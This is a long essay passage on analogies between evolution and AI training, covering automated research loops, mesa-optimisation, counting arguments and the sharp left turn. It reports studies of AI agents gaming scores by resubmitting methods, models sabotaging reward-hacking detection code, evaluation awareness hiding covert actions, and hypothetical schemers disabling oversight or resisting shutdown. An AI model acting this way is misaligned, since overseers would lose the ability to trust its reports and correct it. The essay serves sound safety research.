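These figures depend on a long extrapolation, because the largest network in the experiments had 29 million weights. Tuning the LSTMs better might reduce the Transformer's advantage. The total is 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Some of the difference may come from better training data, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, or from many small innovations they didn't count. Their analysis stops at 2023, so it leaves out most of the recent work on reinforcement learning.

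Older evidence also suggests that small improvements often do not accumulate. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google tested many published modifications of the Transformer in a single codebase. Most did not meaningfully improve performance, and most of those that did were either minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase. Publication was apparently a weak test of whether a method would work elsewhere.

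A few large successes among many failures could also come from blind search, so we have to ask how people found the successes. The correction to Kaplan's rule came from measuring more carefully and had little to do with selection among rival methods. Later researchers traced the original miscalculation to experiments on models that were too small, to uncounted parameters and to an unsuitable training schedule.

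The Transformer is a more mixed case. Its inventors had reasons for the design, but nobody had shown in advance how much its advantage would grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues warn that innovations of this kind can look modest in small experiments, and that some might even look harmful. This counts against the view that selection drives the field, because laboratories can afford to compare large numbers of methods only in small experiments, which can understate the benefits of the most important changes.

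More computation can also look like better methods. Gundlach and colleagues consider Transformers of one fixed design, trained with more computation each year. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but doesn't rise at all when measured against a slightly simpler Transformer. Some of what looked like a series of good ideas was therefore one idea, the 2017 Transformer, combined with more hardware.

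### Systems that evolve programs

Since 2025, several groups have built systems that run the whole loop of proposing, testing and keeping methods. In each of them, a language model takes over the proposing:

| System | What proposes | What tests | What survives | What it gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Gemini models that rewrite a program | A scoring program supplied by the user | High-scoring programs in a database | New best results on about 20% of more than 50 maths problems |
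| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent that rewrites its own code | Programming benchmarks | An archive of working agents | A rise from 20% to 50% on a benchmark of software repairs |
| Autoresearch loops | An agent that edits training code | A training run | The latest version that scored better | Better training recipes, largely from known techniques |
| Automated alignment researchers | Five agents that devise training methods | Safety and capability benchmarks | All results, on a shared forum and leaderboard | Reductions in ten kinds of misbehaviour |

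*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system that draws a parent program and several others from its database and gives them to a language model along with their scores. The model suggests a change, and the system applies it, runs the new program and stores the result. Programs that do poorly on the easier tests don't go on to the harder ones. In one run, the system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969.

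AlphaEvolve meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. The programs vary, a child program keeps most of its parent's code, and programs with better scores have more descendants. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a loop that "mimics natural selection". AlphaEvolve also borrows techniques for preserving diversity. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) mentions separate "islands" of programs and MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best program of each type instead of only the best overall.

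Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system proposed a circuit now built into the company's next AI chips. It also reports that the system took two days to find better rules for managing a computer's fast memory, which had previously taken people months. The company selected these examples and gives no count of failed attempts.

People also do more of the work than the generate-and-select description suggests. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering which constraints and scoring rules would guide it to valid solutions. Natural selection has no counterpart to a user who changes the scoring rules after seeing that the top-scoring solution is useless.

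The Darwin Gödel Machine takes its name partly from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code only after proving that the change would help. Nobody has found a practical way to produce such proofs, so *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) replaces them with tests. This is the reverse of what backpropagation did, which was to improve on mutation by replacing trials with a calculation.

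In each round, the Darwin Gödel Machine picks parents from its archive, and each parent writes a modified version of itself. Versions that still work join the archive, even if they aren't the best so far, because a mediocre agent may have an excellent descendant. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which measures how productive an agent's clade (the agent and all its descendants) is. Both systems change the software around a language model but not its weights. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people set fixed rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive.

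### Agents that edit training code

A simpler loop became popular in 2026. *Project Auto-World* (2026) traces it to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who called it auto-research. The instructions in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tell an agent to edit a training file, run it, keep the change if the score improves, otherwise restore the old version, and repeat. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) uses a similar loop to build medical models, and also keeps changes that simplify the code without affecting the score.

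This loop has one line of descent and no population, like the strictest form of the search that Whitelam and colleagues analysed. The agent also reads the results of its earlier attempts, so it can work out why a change failed and try something else. This differs from natural selection, in which a failed variant leaves no descendants and no record.

When scores are noisy, keeping whatever scores better can preserve changes that don't help. Suppose an agent tries 100 changes, none of which has any effect, and keeps each one that beats the best score so far. The chance that attempt k sets a new record is 1/(k + 1), because the baseline and the first k attempts are all equally likely to have the highest score. Adding these chances shows that the agent would keep about four useless changes on average. The recorded score would rise by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise, with no real improvement.

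Repeated measurement reduces this problem. In *Weight Coding* (2026), an agent edits the weights of a commercial recommendation system directly instead of its training code. It remeasures large effects on data from other days and discards any edit whose effect changes sign. The agent tested more than 2,000 combinations of edits, and engineers then chose which candidates to try on real users.

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), a loop of this kind improved all three of its starting training recipes by applying known techniques, without human help during the search. But agents can also get stuck, making repetitive proposals or fixating on one setting. To address such faults, *Bilevel Autoresearch* (2026) adds a second loop, in which a language model reads the search program, looks for ideas in fields such as Bayesian optimisation,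 and rewrites the program.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives the most detailed account of a loop that improves AI models. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on one fault at a time, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent read a literature survey, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour.

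The score on each benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

closed = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, its ordinary average is 33%, but its geometric mean is zero. An agent therefore can't win by improving only the easiest benchmark. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities were disqualified, and one benchmark stayed hidden from the agents.

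For all ten faults, the highest-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 tested over 50 sets of training data on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. After 60 hours, the best version scored 65% on an alignment audit. The released model, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

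Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas. On the seven faults those ideas covered, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human method. But the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from about 150 attempts. The comparison is better evidence for the value of feedback and repeated trials than for the quality of the agents' ideas, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest.

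They also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. Without the forum where agents read one another's results, the share of the gap closed on sycophancy fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Without the literature survey, it fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. The forum carries gains from one round to the next, as inheritance does, while the survey supplies knowledge that people already had. Each figure comes from a single run, so the survey's apparent advantage is only suggestive.

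A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, which is Weng's post-selection done by a machine. Only one of these reached the top three on its leaderboard. A harder problem arises when there is no good benchmark. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that much alignment research is difficult to grade, and that work could pass review with systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice.

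### Whether a language model's proposals are blind

*Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes the language models in one early system of this kind as "intelligent mutation operators". If Campbell was right that all new knowledge comes from blind variation and selection, that intelligence must come from earlier selection. A language model picks its words partly at random, but its proposals can still be informed because the probabilities depend on the code it is given and on what it learned in training.

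Ji and Ding (2026), in *Rehearse*, measured how well a language model can predict, before any test, which of two changes to machine-learning code will improve the result. They used 296 pairs in which one change had improved the result and the other had not. When the model reached a firm verdict, it picked the right change 79.5% of the time. Guessing would be right half the time, so each verdict supplied about 0.27 bits of information. Agents that used such comparisons to decide which ideas to run got better results from the same number of training runs. However, the pairs came from published papers, so the model may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

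The work can be divided between the proposer and the test. Let b be the chance that a blind change helps and p the chance that a model's proposal helps. Then

log2(1/b) = log2(p/b) + log2(1/p)

The left side is the information needed to find one improvement. The first term on the right is the part the proposer supplies, and the second is the part selection supplies. If one in a million blind edits helps, and one in ten of the proposer's suggestions does, the proposer supplies about 16.6 bits and selection about 3.3.

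The change from FunSearch to its successor, AlphaEvolve, suggests a large shift of this kind. FunSearch used millions of samples from small language models and did not benefit from larger ones. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of samples and does better as the underlying model improves. A thousandfold reduction corresponds to about 10 bits, although the systems also differ in other ways, such as how much information each prompt contains.

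A defender of Campbell could reply, with some justification, that the model's knowledge is the result of past selection, because the literature records what worked. In an example from Novikov and colleagues, the model recommends the training algorithm AdamW over the older Adam, a preference it could have learned from other people's experiments. But papers also contain proofs and explanations. To count those as blind variation, we would have to assume that the reasoning behind them was blind trial and error too, which is the point in dispute.

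A proposer can also be well informed without being original. When Anthropic's agents looked for methods to reduce sycophancy, 98% of those they tried were versions of one known approach. For power seeking, 95% were versions of another. Chen and colleagues then ran agents whose proposals had to satisfy a language model that judged novelty. On that model's scale, the novelty of the winning methods rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking, while the human ideas scored 36 and 41. The more novel methods did at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. In open-ended audits, the new method for power seeking did much better than the conventional one, but the new method for sycophancy did worse.

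## Whether passing tests shows what a system is aiming at

The Anthropic agents' new method for reducing sycophancy did worse in the audits, but a developer who looked only at the benchmarks would have had no reason to reject it. Some researchers fear a more serious version of this problem, in which a system passes every test while pursuing a goal its developers never intended. This would not require luck, because it could happen in any process that chooses mechanisms by their behaviour.

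### Different goals behind the same behaviour

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) sets out the argument in detail. It calls a system an optimiser if the system searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did all the searching. A trained network might be an optimiser if training happened to produce a network that makes plans. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective, to distinguish it from the base objective, which training uses to score the network.

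Developers choose the base objective, but they can't set the mesa-objective directly. Training looks for weights θ that maximise

O_base(π_θ)

where π_θ is the network's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions. The network, in turn, chooses π_θ to maximise its own O_mesa. The mesa-objective affects the training score only through the policy, so two goals that lead to the same policy get the same score.

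Suppose an agent learns to find the door in a maze, and every door in training is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red then earn the same reward. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent whose goal is to reach something red would navigate just as skilfully, but to a red object instead of a door. Hubinger and colleagues call such an agent pseudo-aligned.

Adding blue doors to the training mazes would solve that problem. Another of their examples is harder to fix. Pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. An agent whose goal is light and an agent whose goal is pressing buttons will both press as often as they can. The reward arrives only after the delay, so a person studying the data could work out that the reward was for the light. But if training scores only behaviour, it can't favour the agent with the right goal.

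A mistaken belief can also hide a bad goal. A cleaning robot whose goal was to minimize the amount of matter in existence would clean well as long as it believed that cleaning destroyed dirt. Once it learned that cleaning only moves dirt, it would stop, although its goal hadn't changed.

These examples all assume a system with a definite goal and some ability to plan. Flint's worry about a trained sorting network applies even if the network has neither. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that an internal search may not be enough to give a system a coherent goal.

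### Humans and genetic fitness

The best-known evidence for the argument is human behaviour. Natural selection favours genes that spread, and biologists measure this with inclusive genetic fitness, which counts copies passed on through relatives as well as through an individual's own children. But few people care how common their genes are. Hubinger and colleagues suggest the decision not to have children as a possible example of this difference between what selection favours and what people want. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of contraception. Selection favoured a desire for sex because sex led to children, but people later found ways to have sex without having children.

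In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky asked why evolution gave people any motive other than fitness. One reason is that no human brain had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago. Hubinger and colleagues add that pursuing fitness directly would take too much thought even for someone who had the concept. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly reduces its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Pain is a much quicker guide. They expect training in complex environments to favour proxies like pain for the same reason.

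An obvious reply is that many people do want children. Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *A lot of people want kids*, part of their book's online material, that hardly anyone tries to have as many as possible. For instance, sperm banks pay their donors rather than charging them. Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a treatment that replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different machinery, preventing every illness and leaving the child's personality unchanged. They expect most parents would want it once it had proved safe, which would show that parents care about their children rather than their genes.

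This depends on what a gene is. *The Evolution Argument Sucks*, a 2026 post, distinguishes a gene as a piece of DNA from a gene as an inherited difference in traits, and holds that selection works on the second. An animal that filled its cells with spare copies of its DNA would be no fitter. If the treated children could pass on their traits through the new machinery, their parents would still be propagating genes in the second sense. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say whether the children could do this.

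The size of a population doesn't show what its members are trying to do. Wheat, for example, has spread widely and has no aims. A participant in the online discussion *Are humans misaligned with evolution* calls humanity "an excellent example of inner alignment success" because our species has spread so widely, but that spread doesn't show what humans are aiming at.

Soares separates two claims in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*. The first is that people regularly give up some fitness for other things they value. The second is that if an AI's objectives included goodness only in the way that human values include fitness, the future would not be particularly good. Human behaviour is strong evidence for the first claim, but it can't establish how closely an AI's goals would match the ones its developers intended. Hubinger and colleagues present evolution as an "evocative analogy" and, to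 some extent, an existence proof. Evolution does prove that selection can produce a planner whose goals differ from the selection criterion, but one case can't show how often that happens.

### Shaping a genome and shaping a network

Quintin Pope argues that the human case is a poor guide to AI training, because selection could shape human motives only through the genome, whereas gradient descent changes a network's weights directly. Selection couldn't attach people's motives to the concept of genetic fitness, because their ancestors didn't have that concept. A language model learns about honesty and human welfare from its training text, so post-training can draw on those concepts.

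Hubinger and colleagues had noticed part of this difference. They describe DNA as an information funnel. Early humans could not see or hear anything that revealed genes existed, so a desire to spread them would have required an inborn model of genetics. A desire for food is much easier to specify, because people can smell and taste food.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the difference makes matters worse. They argue that the genome's small size made real friendliness and honesty simpler for evolution to produce than faked versions, and that a large network doesn't have this limit. In the online material for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they add that a model can understand a trait without having it, just as it can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk.

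Both sides are right about the network's capacity. It removes one obstacle that kept evolution from instilling its "objective", and it also removes a reason evolution sometimes produced real honesty. We can't infer from either fact which concepts will control a model's behaviour after training.

Steven Byrnes, who rejects evolution as a model of AI development, offers a version of the warning that avoids the genome problem. He imagines a designer who built the first humans, giving them a learning algorithm and sensible drives, such as a liking for sweet food and an urge to explore. A hundred thousand years later, she finds them drinking cola, exploring video games and taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. These results would have surprised her even though she wrote the reward function herself.

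### Whether fitness was ever the target

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength*, Kaj Sotala objects to an earlier step in the analogy. He argues that selection acts on particular traits, and that fitness only measures how strongly it acts. When factories blackened English cities, dark moths became more common because they were harder for birds to see. When the air cleared, selection favoured light moths again. Biologists can say that fitness was rising in both periods, even though selection favoured opposite colours.

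In Sotala's example, bacteria go through a cycle. A strain that makes both a toxin and its antidote kills its rivals. Once all the survivors are immune, making the toxin wastes energy, so selection favours bacteria that make only the antidote. Once the toxin has disappeared, making the antidote wastes energy too, so selection favours bacteria that make neither. These bacteria aren't immune, so a strain that makes both has the advantage again. Selection can also lower the average fitness of a population. Bushes that grow trunks outcompete their neighbours by shading them, but a forest of such plants produces less fruit than the bushes did.

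*Concepts of fitness and selection* also supports the biology. It examines four definitions of fitness and concludes that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection. According to the paper, this is why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

Sotala infers that selection gave people many desires and a way of weighing them that depends on circumstances. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who need children as workers. People also limited their families by infanticide and neglect long before modern contraception. On this account, people who use contraception are still acting on the same mixture of desires, so contraception didn't break a link between human motives and what selection favoured. A developer can keep one criterion throughout training, so Sotala expects an AI to stick to it more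 reliably than people stick to reproduction.

Some readers of the post objected. One compared evolution to a program learning Go, where the goal is always to win, even though the winning moves change as the opponents improve. Sotala replied that the bacteria were more like a program rewarded for winning, then for losing, then for winning again. Another reader pointed out that, unlike many industrial societies today, forager societies did not have birth rates below replacement.

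The same discussion produced a better objection, which doesn't require a single target. The drive to breathe prescribes one action, but people have to work out how to act on curiosity or the fear of death. For most of history, those drives could not lead anyone to eradicate a disease, but once people had learned enough biology, they eradicated smallpox. An AI with similarly abstract drives could also start behaving in new ways when its knowledge or circumstances changed. Sotala accepted that behaviour might shift by some unknown amount, but denied that human history shows it will shift catastrophically by default.

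His account of selection seems right, but his optimism about AI depends on developers using one constant criterion. They do so in pretraining, whereas post-training mixes examples, preferences and several kinds of reward, so it is more like his picture of evolution than he acknowledges. Even a constant criterion would not have helped with the agent in the maze, which could get full reward throughout training by looking for red things.

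### What a reward changes

Alex Turner criticises a different assumption, that a system trained on rewards will come to aim at reward. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action. If a trainer rewards an agent each time it puts rubbish in a bin, the agent is processing information about rubbish and bins when it acts. Training therefore reinforces those computations, and the agent may never represent the reward.

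In GRPO, the advantage A_i determines how much the algorithm raises or lowers the probability of an answer, but the network doesn't have to receive A_i as an input. A reward is therefore more like a setting on the training procedure than a prize the network collects.

Turner's argument shows that a network trained on reward won't necessarily want reward, but it doesn't show that the network will want what the developers want. In the maze, reward would strengthen a computation that leads to red objects just as readily as one that leads to doors. The network could also still learn to seek reward. If a model can use information about its training to work out which answer will score best, and that reasoning leads to the highest-scoring answers, training will reinforce the reasoning.

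### Dogs as a closer comparison

The response to Yudkowsky and Soares that compares training with selective breeding draws a more hopeful lesson from biology. Breeders, like AI developers, choose both the environment and the behaviour they want. Compared with wolves, dogs have stronger hormonal responses to human faces, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and smaller adrenal glands. Many breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked. According to the response, judging a language model by whether it maximises its reward in every possible setting is like blaming dogs for not maximising their genetic fitness, which they weren't bred to do.

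But dogs have only shown that they are friendly at a dog's level of ability. According to the response itself, a superintelligent dog probably wouldn't be safe, since it might replace its owners with people who had more time to play. Breeding doesn't solve the problem of hidden motives either. A breeder who selects puppies that come when called may be selecting for affection or for appetite, and won't find out which until the puppies can get food from someone else. The comparison is a good answer to the claim that selection can't produce reliable behaviour, but it leaves open what happens when an animal or a model gains abilities that nobody could test during selection.

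### Counting the goals that would pass

The counting argument reaches a pessimistic conclusion without relying on evolution. In Hubinger and colleagues' version, many objectives may perform equally well in training, but only one is the objective the developers meant. A mesa-optimiser with any of the others is pseudo-aligned, so they conclude that most mesa-optimisers that do well in training will have the wrong goal. Later versions apply this reasoning to deception. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to behave well until deployment, so there seem to be far more possible deceptive systems than honest ones.

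Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would wrongly predict that neural networks never generalise. Suppose a network trains on 60 labelled pictures of cats and dogs, then has to label 40 new ones. There are 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion, ways to label the new pictures, and only 102,091 of them get at least 36 right. If every labelling that fits the training data were equally likely, the chance of reaching 90% on the new pictures would be about 1 in 11 million.

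Real networks routinely do that well on new pictures. Fitting the training data doesn't guarantee this, because a large network can also memorise randomly assigned labels. Training must therefore strongly favour some solutions over others, so counting them all equally is useless for predicting which kind it will produce. This refutes the simplest version of the argument, for both labels and goals.

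Hubinger replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights, where simple functions take up more room, as in the volume hypothesis. This version of the counting argument predicts that networks will generalise. The 2019 paper had already combined counting with simplicity, arguing that with so many unwanted goals available, several would probably be simpler than any version of the intended one.

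Suppose training favours each goal with a weight proportional to 2^(−k), where k is the number of bits needed to specify the goal. The number of unwanted goals then matters much less than how simple the simplest ones are. A thousand unwanted goals that each need 20 more bits than the intended goal would together have about 0.1% of its weight, while a single unwanted goal that needs 20 fewer bits would have about a million times its weight.

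What counts as simple also depends on what the network already represents. After pretraining on human text, "tell the truth" and "say what the person rating this answer will like" may both be easy to specify, and a network following either rule would pass most tests. Counting arguments don't show which rule a network has learned. Nor does the fact that networks generalise well, since both rules are good generalisations of the training data.

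### Which motives would training select?

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a more specific way to make predictions in 2025, which they call the behavioural selection model. It treats an AI's behaviour as the product of "cognitive patterns", which gain or lose influence according to the actions they cause. The model then asks which patterns would act during training in ways that get them selected. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds:

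| Pattern | Why it would do well in training | What it might do after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | It wants reward, or influence in deployment, for its own sake | Look for new ways to get reward, including manipulation |
| Schemer | It wants influence in order to pursue some other long-term goal | Disable oversight, shape later models or try to take control |
| Kludge | It has a collection of narrower aims that happened to earn reward | Repeat familiar tricks, with little ability to carry out unprecedented plans |

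All three could behave identically in training. They would all reward hack where they could, exploiting flaws in the scoring to earn reward without doing the task as intended. A system that aimed only to do the task as intended would be at a disadvantage wherever cheating scored higher. Qiu and colleagues saw a simple case of reward hacking when a model trained to be brief produced nonsense symbols. On this account, a developer who finds reward hacking learns very little about what to expect later until they know which pattern caused it.

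The equation for how training on selected answers changes their shares gives a rough idea of how such a contest might go. If two patterns always earn the same reward, the ratio between them never changes, so the one that starts out more common stays more common. If scheming earns 1% less reward than a rival pattern in each round, perhaps because the system spends effort on plans that don't help with the task, then after 500 rounds the ratio of scheming to its rival falls to 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, of its starting value. A small disadvantage could therefore have a large effect, but only if it lowers the score.

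This is selection only in a loose sense, as with a model's sampled answers, because the patterns share one set of weights. The behavioural selection model is useful to the extent that gradient descent has the same effect as selection would, and nobody has shown that it does for motives.

The follow-up acknowledges two larger omissions. An AI might change its aims by reflecting on them, and such reflection could be the main influence on what it wants. Much of human motivation comes from culture, and AIs with long memories that communicate with one another might develop something like a culture after deployment. If either process has a strong effect, knowing exactly what training selected would not be enough to predict a system's goals.

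### Evidence from trained models

*The Evolution Argument Sucks* recommends replacing the analogy with direct evidence. It compares using the analogy to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of all past wars, even though facts about that war are available. In 2005, a comparison with evolution might have been a reasonable part of a best guess about AI. Researchers can now train a model in a chosen way and observe how it behaves in other situations, and the post considers even poor evidence of that kind better than the analogy. The post is right about forecasting, but the general argument about tests doesn't need the analogy, so the experiments have to answer that argument too.

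In a 2025 study, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code and didn't mention the flaws. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of these, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers.

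In a control experiment, the code was equally insecure, but the user had asked for it for a computer-security class, and the model did not become misaligned on the other questions. Another model gave bad answers only when a trigger appeared in the prompt, so it would have passed any test that left the trigger out.

The trigger result directly supports those who doubt that passing tests shows what a system will do elsewhere. The main result supports them too, since nobody had trained the model to talk about enslaving people. But the control is evidence against the idea that training picks a goal more or less at random from all those that fit the training data. The two models had learned to write the same code, and their later behaviour differed because of the apparent reason for writing it. That is consistent with Pope's view that training works through human concepts the model already has.

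In 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that bad behaviour spread in a similar way from reward hacking. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending a program early so that the tests appeared to pass. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks used in Anthropic's training where they knew cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in areas that the rewards did not cover. When they asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

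Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. This is a realistic case of the red-door problem, in which the test covered too few situations. The experiment shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often, because the researchers supplied the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks would work.

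They also found that when the training prompt told the model that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but its misalignment elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The rewarded behaviour was nearly the same with and without this instruction, so behaviour alone can't explain the difference. This supports the behavioural selection model's focus on what motivates an action. It also shows that developers can influence those motivations without being able to read the weights, which is more encouraging than the counting argument would suggest.

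Tests become harder to interpret if a model can recognise them. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written principles against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information or breaking rules. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, they found that awareness of being tested made covert actions less likely. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

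In an experimental OpenAI training run, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real situations but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 2% of tests, developers will measure a misbehaviour rate of 9.8%. If it recognises 20.6%, they will measure about 7.9%, which is still informative. But if it recognised 99%, they would measure 0.1%, a hundredth of the real rate.

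The rise in models' awareness of being tested supports those who distrust tests, but it isn't evidence of a hidden goal. A model can notice that a task looks artificial and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. Researchers also usually detect awareness from what a model writes in its reasoning, so they miss any recognition that it doesn't write down. They can learn more by measuring how much a model's behaviour changes when they make the same task look more or less like a test.

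## Forecasts drawn from biological evolution

People also use evolution to predict how AI development will go. They have argued that AI capabilities will jump suddenly, that competition will produce selfish systems, and that we can estimate how hard AI is to build from the computation evolution used. These forecasts rely on different facts about evolution, so one can be wrong without affecting the others.

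### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicted that some team's AI will start to do well far outside the situations it trained on, and will master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology to the point where it could threaten the whole world more or less by itself. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and cites humans as a precedent. People reached the Moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineering, because abilities that had evolved for other purposes turned out to be general enough. Human flying machines also far exceed other animals in speed, altitude and the cargo they can carry.

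The prediction doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI redesigns itself and the improved version repeats the process. Soares points out that people surpassed other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

He also expects a system to stop behaving well after the jump in capability. Many kinds of training teach a system to think accurately and usefully, so they all push it towards the same general abilities. He sees nothing that pushes as strongly towards the goals its developers intended. In his example, a laboratory trains an AI to let its operators shut it down. The training seems to work until the AI can reason well enough to see that being shut down would stop it from getting what it wants. This half of the forecast relies on the comparison with genetic fitness, which shows that goals can diverge in this way but not how often they do. The jump in capability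 is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

Pope's reply, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, gives a specific cause for the human jump. Animals learn throughout their lives, but on his account all that learning disappears when they die, and only their genes reach the next generation. Human culture lets some of the learning through. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

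2 × 20 × 365 × 24 × 60 × 60 ≈ 1.26 billion updates per generation

If one part in 10,000 of this learning enters the culture, the culture gains the equivalent of about 126,000 updates for each generation of selection. Pope rounds this down and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than genes.

The calculation treats one brain update as equal to one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks this favours evolution, if anything, but MacKay's model of recombination, in which selection can correct about 4,000 sites per generation, suggests otherwise. If each brain update that enters the culture adds one bit, culture's advantage over evolution falls from a factor of 126,000 to about 30. The true ratio is unknown because nobody has measured how much a brain update adds or how much of it survives. But even a thirtyfold increase would look abrupt on an evolutionary timescale,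 so Pope's explanation doesn't depend on his exact figure.

Pope argues that AI developers have no similar loss to recover from. To repeat the human jump, they would have to give an inner learner billions of times more computation than the process that shapes it, let it run unsupervised, and then delete almost everything it learned. He considers this as absurd as a car company using landmines as hubcaps. He cites one method of training in two nested loops that used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner loop than on the outer one. Later work got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner loop's computation.

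Developers discard the old model's training when they train a new model from random weights. Pope replies that each leading model uses so much more computation than its predecessor that reusing the earlier runs would gain little. If each model uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier runs together used only 11% of the computation used for the newest.

He also doubted that OpenAI used as much computation in total to tune GPT-4 as it did for the final training run. Epoch AI estimates that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, which makes his claim less certain, although much of the rest went to things other than tuning. Even if all of it had gone to tuning, the ratio of tuning to final training would be about ten, far below a billion.

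### Objections to Pope's explanation

Other animals also pass on some of what they learn. Young songbirds learn songs from adults, and many mammals copy their parents, so each generation's learning was never entirely lost. If passing on more was so valuable, we need to know why that ability didn't evolve earlier. Perhaps something else changed first, such as language, fire or cooperation in larger groups, and gave people more worth learning from each other. Pope's argument requires that we understand the human jump well enough to say its cause is missing from AI development. The cause he proposes is plausible, but the evidence doesn't rule out others.

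Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope explains only part of human progress. Byrnes argues that besides passing ideas on, people have to select the good ones and keep building on them. For example, a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper will come out knowing more mathematics, even with no new data or proof-checking software, because they can tell when an idea makes sense and they get better at judging this as they work.

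Language models already absorb ideas on a huge scale, which is the part Pope emphasises. Byrnes argued that the models available when he wrote did not select ideas in a lasting way, because when a model noticed a mistake during a conversation, the mistake stayed in its weights. He expects future systems to have the whole combination. A better algorithm might bring the change in a single training run, but he thinks a gradual change is more likely, perhaps over a couple of years. His forecast is therefore about a missing ability, and he uses human history only to show what that ability can do.

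Zvi Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects to the word "no". He argues that if civilisation had developed gradually over millions of years, and people had consciously tried to maximise their genetic fitness, almost everybody would have found that reassuring about AI, so the actual history must count at least slightly the other way. His logic is right, but how much the history counts depends on how likely AI is to share the cause of the human jump. Pope and Byrnes both offer more on that question than the fact that the jump happened.

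### Faster progress through automated research

Pope does think AI progress could speed up sharply, by either of two routes. AIs could contribute to AI research, and progress would accelerate around the time they contribute more than people do. Or they could seek out new training data for themselves, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments. He expects both routes to produce a smaller relative jump than culture did, and he expects that researchers will be able to study both in existing systems.

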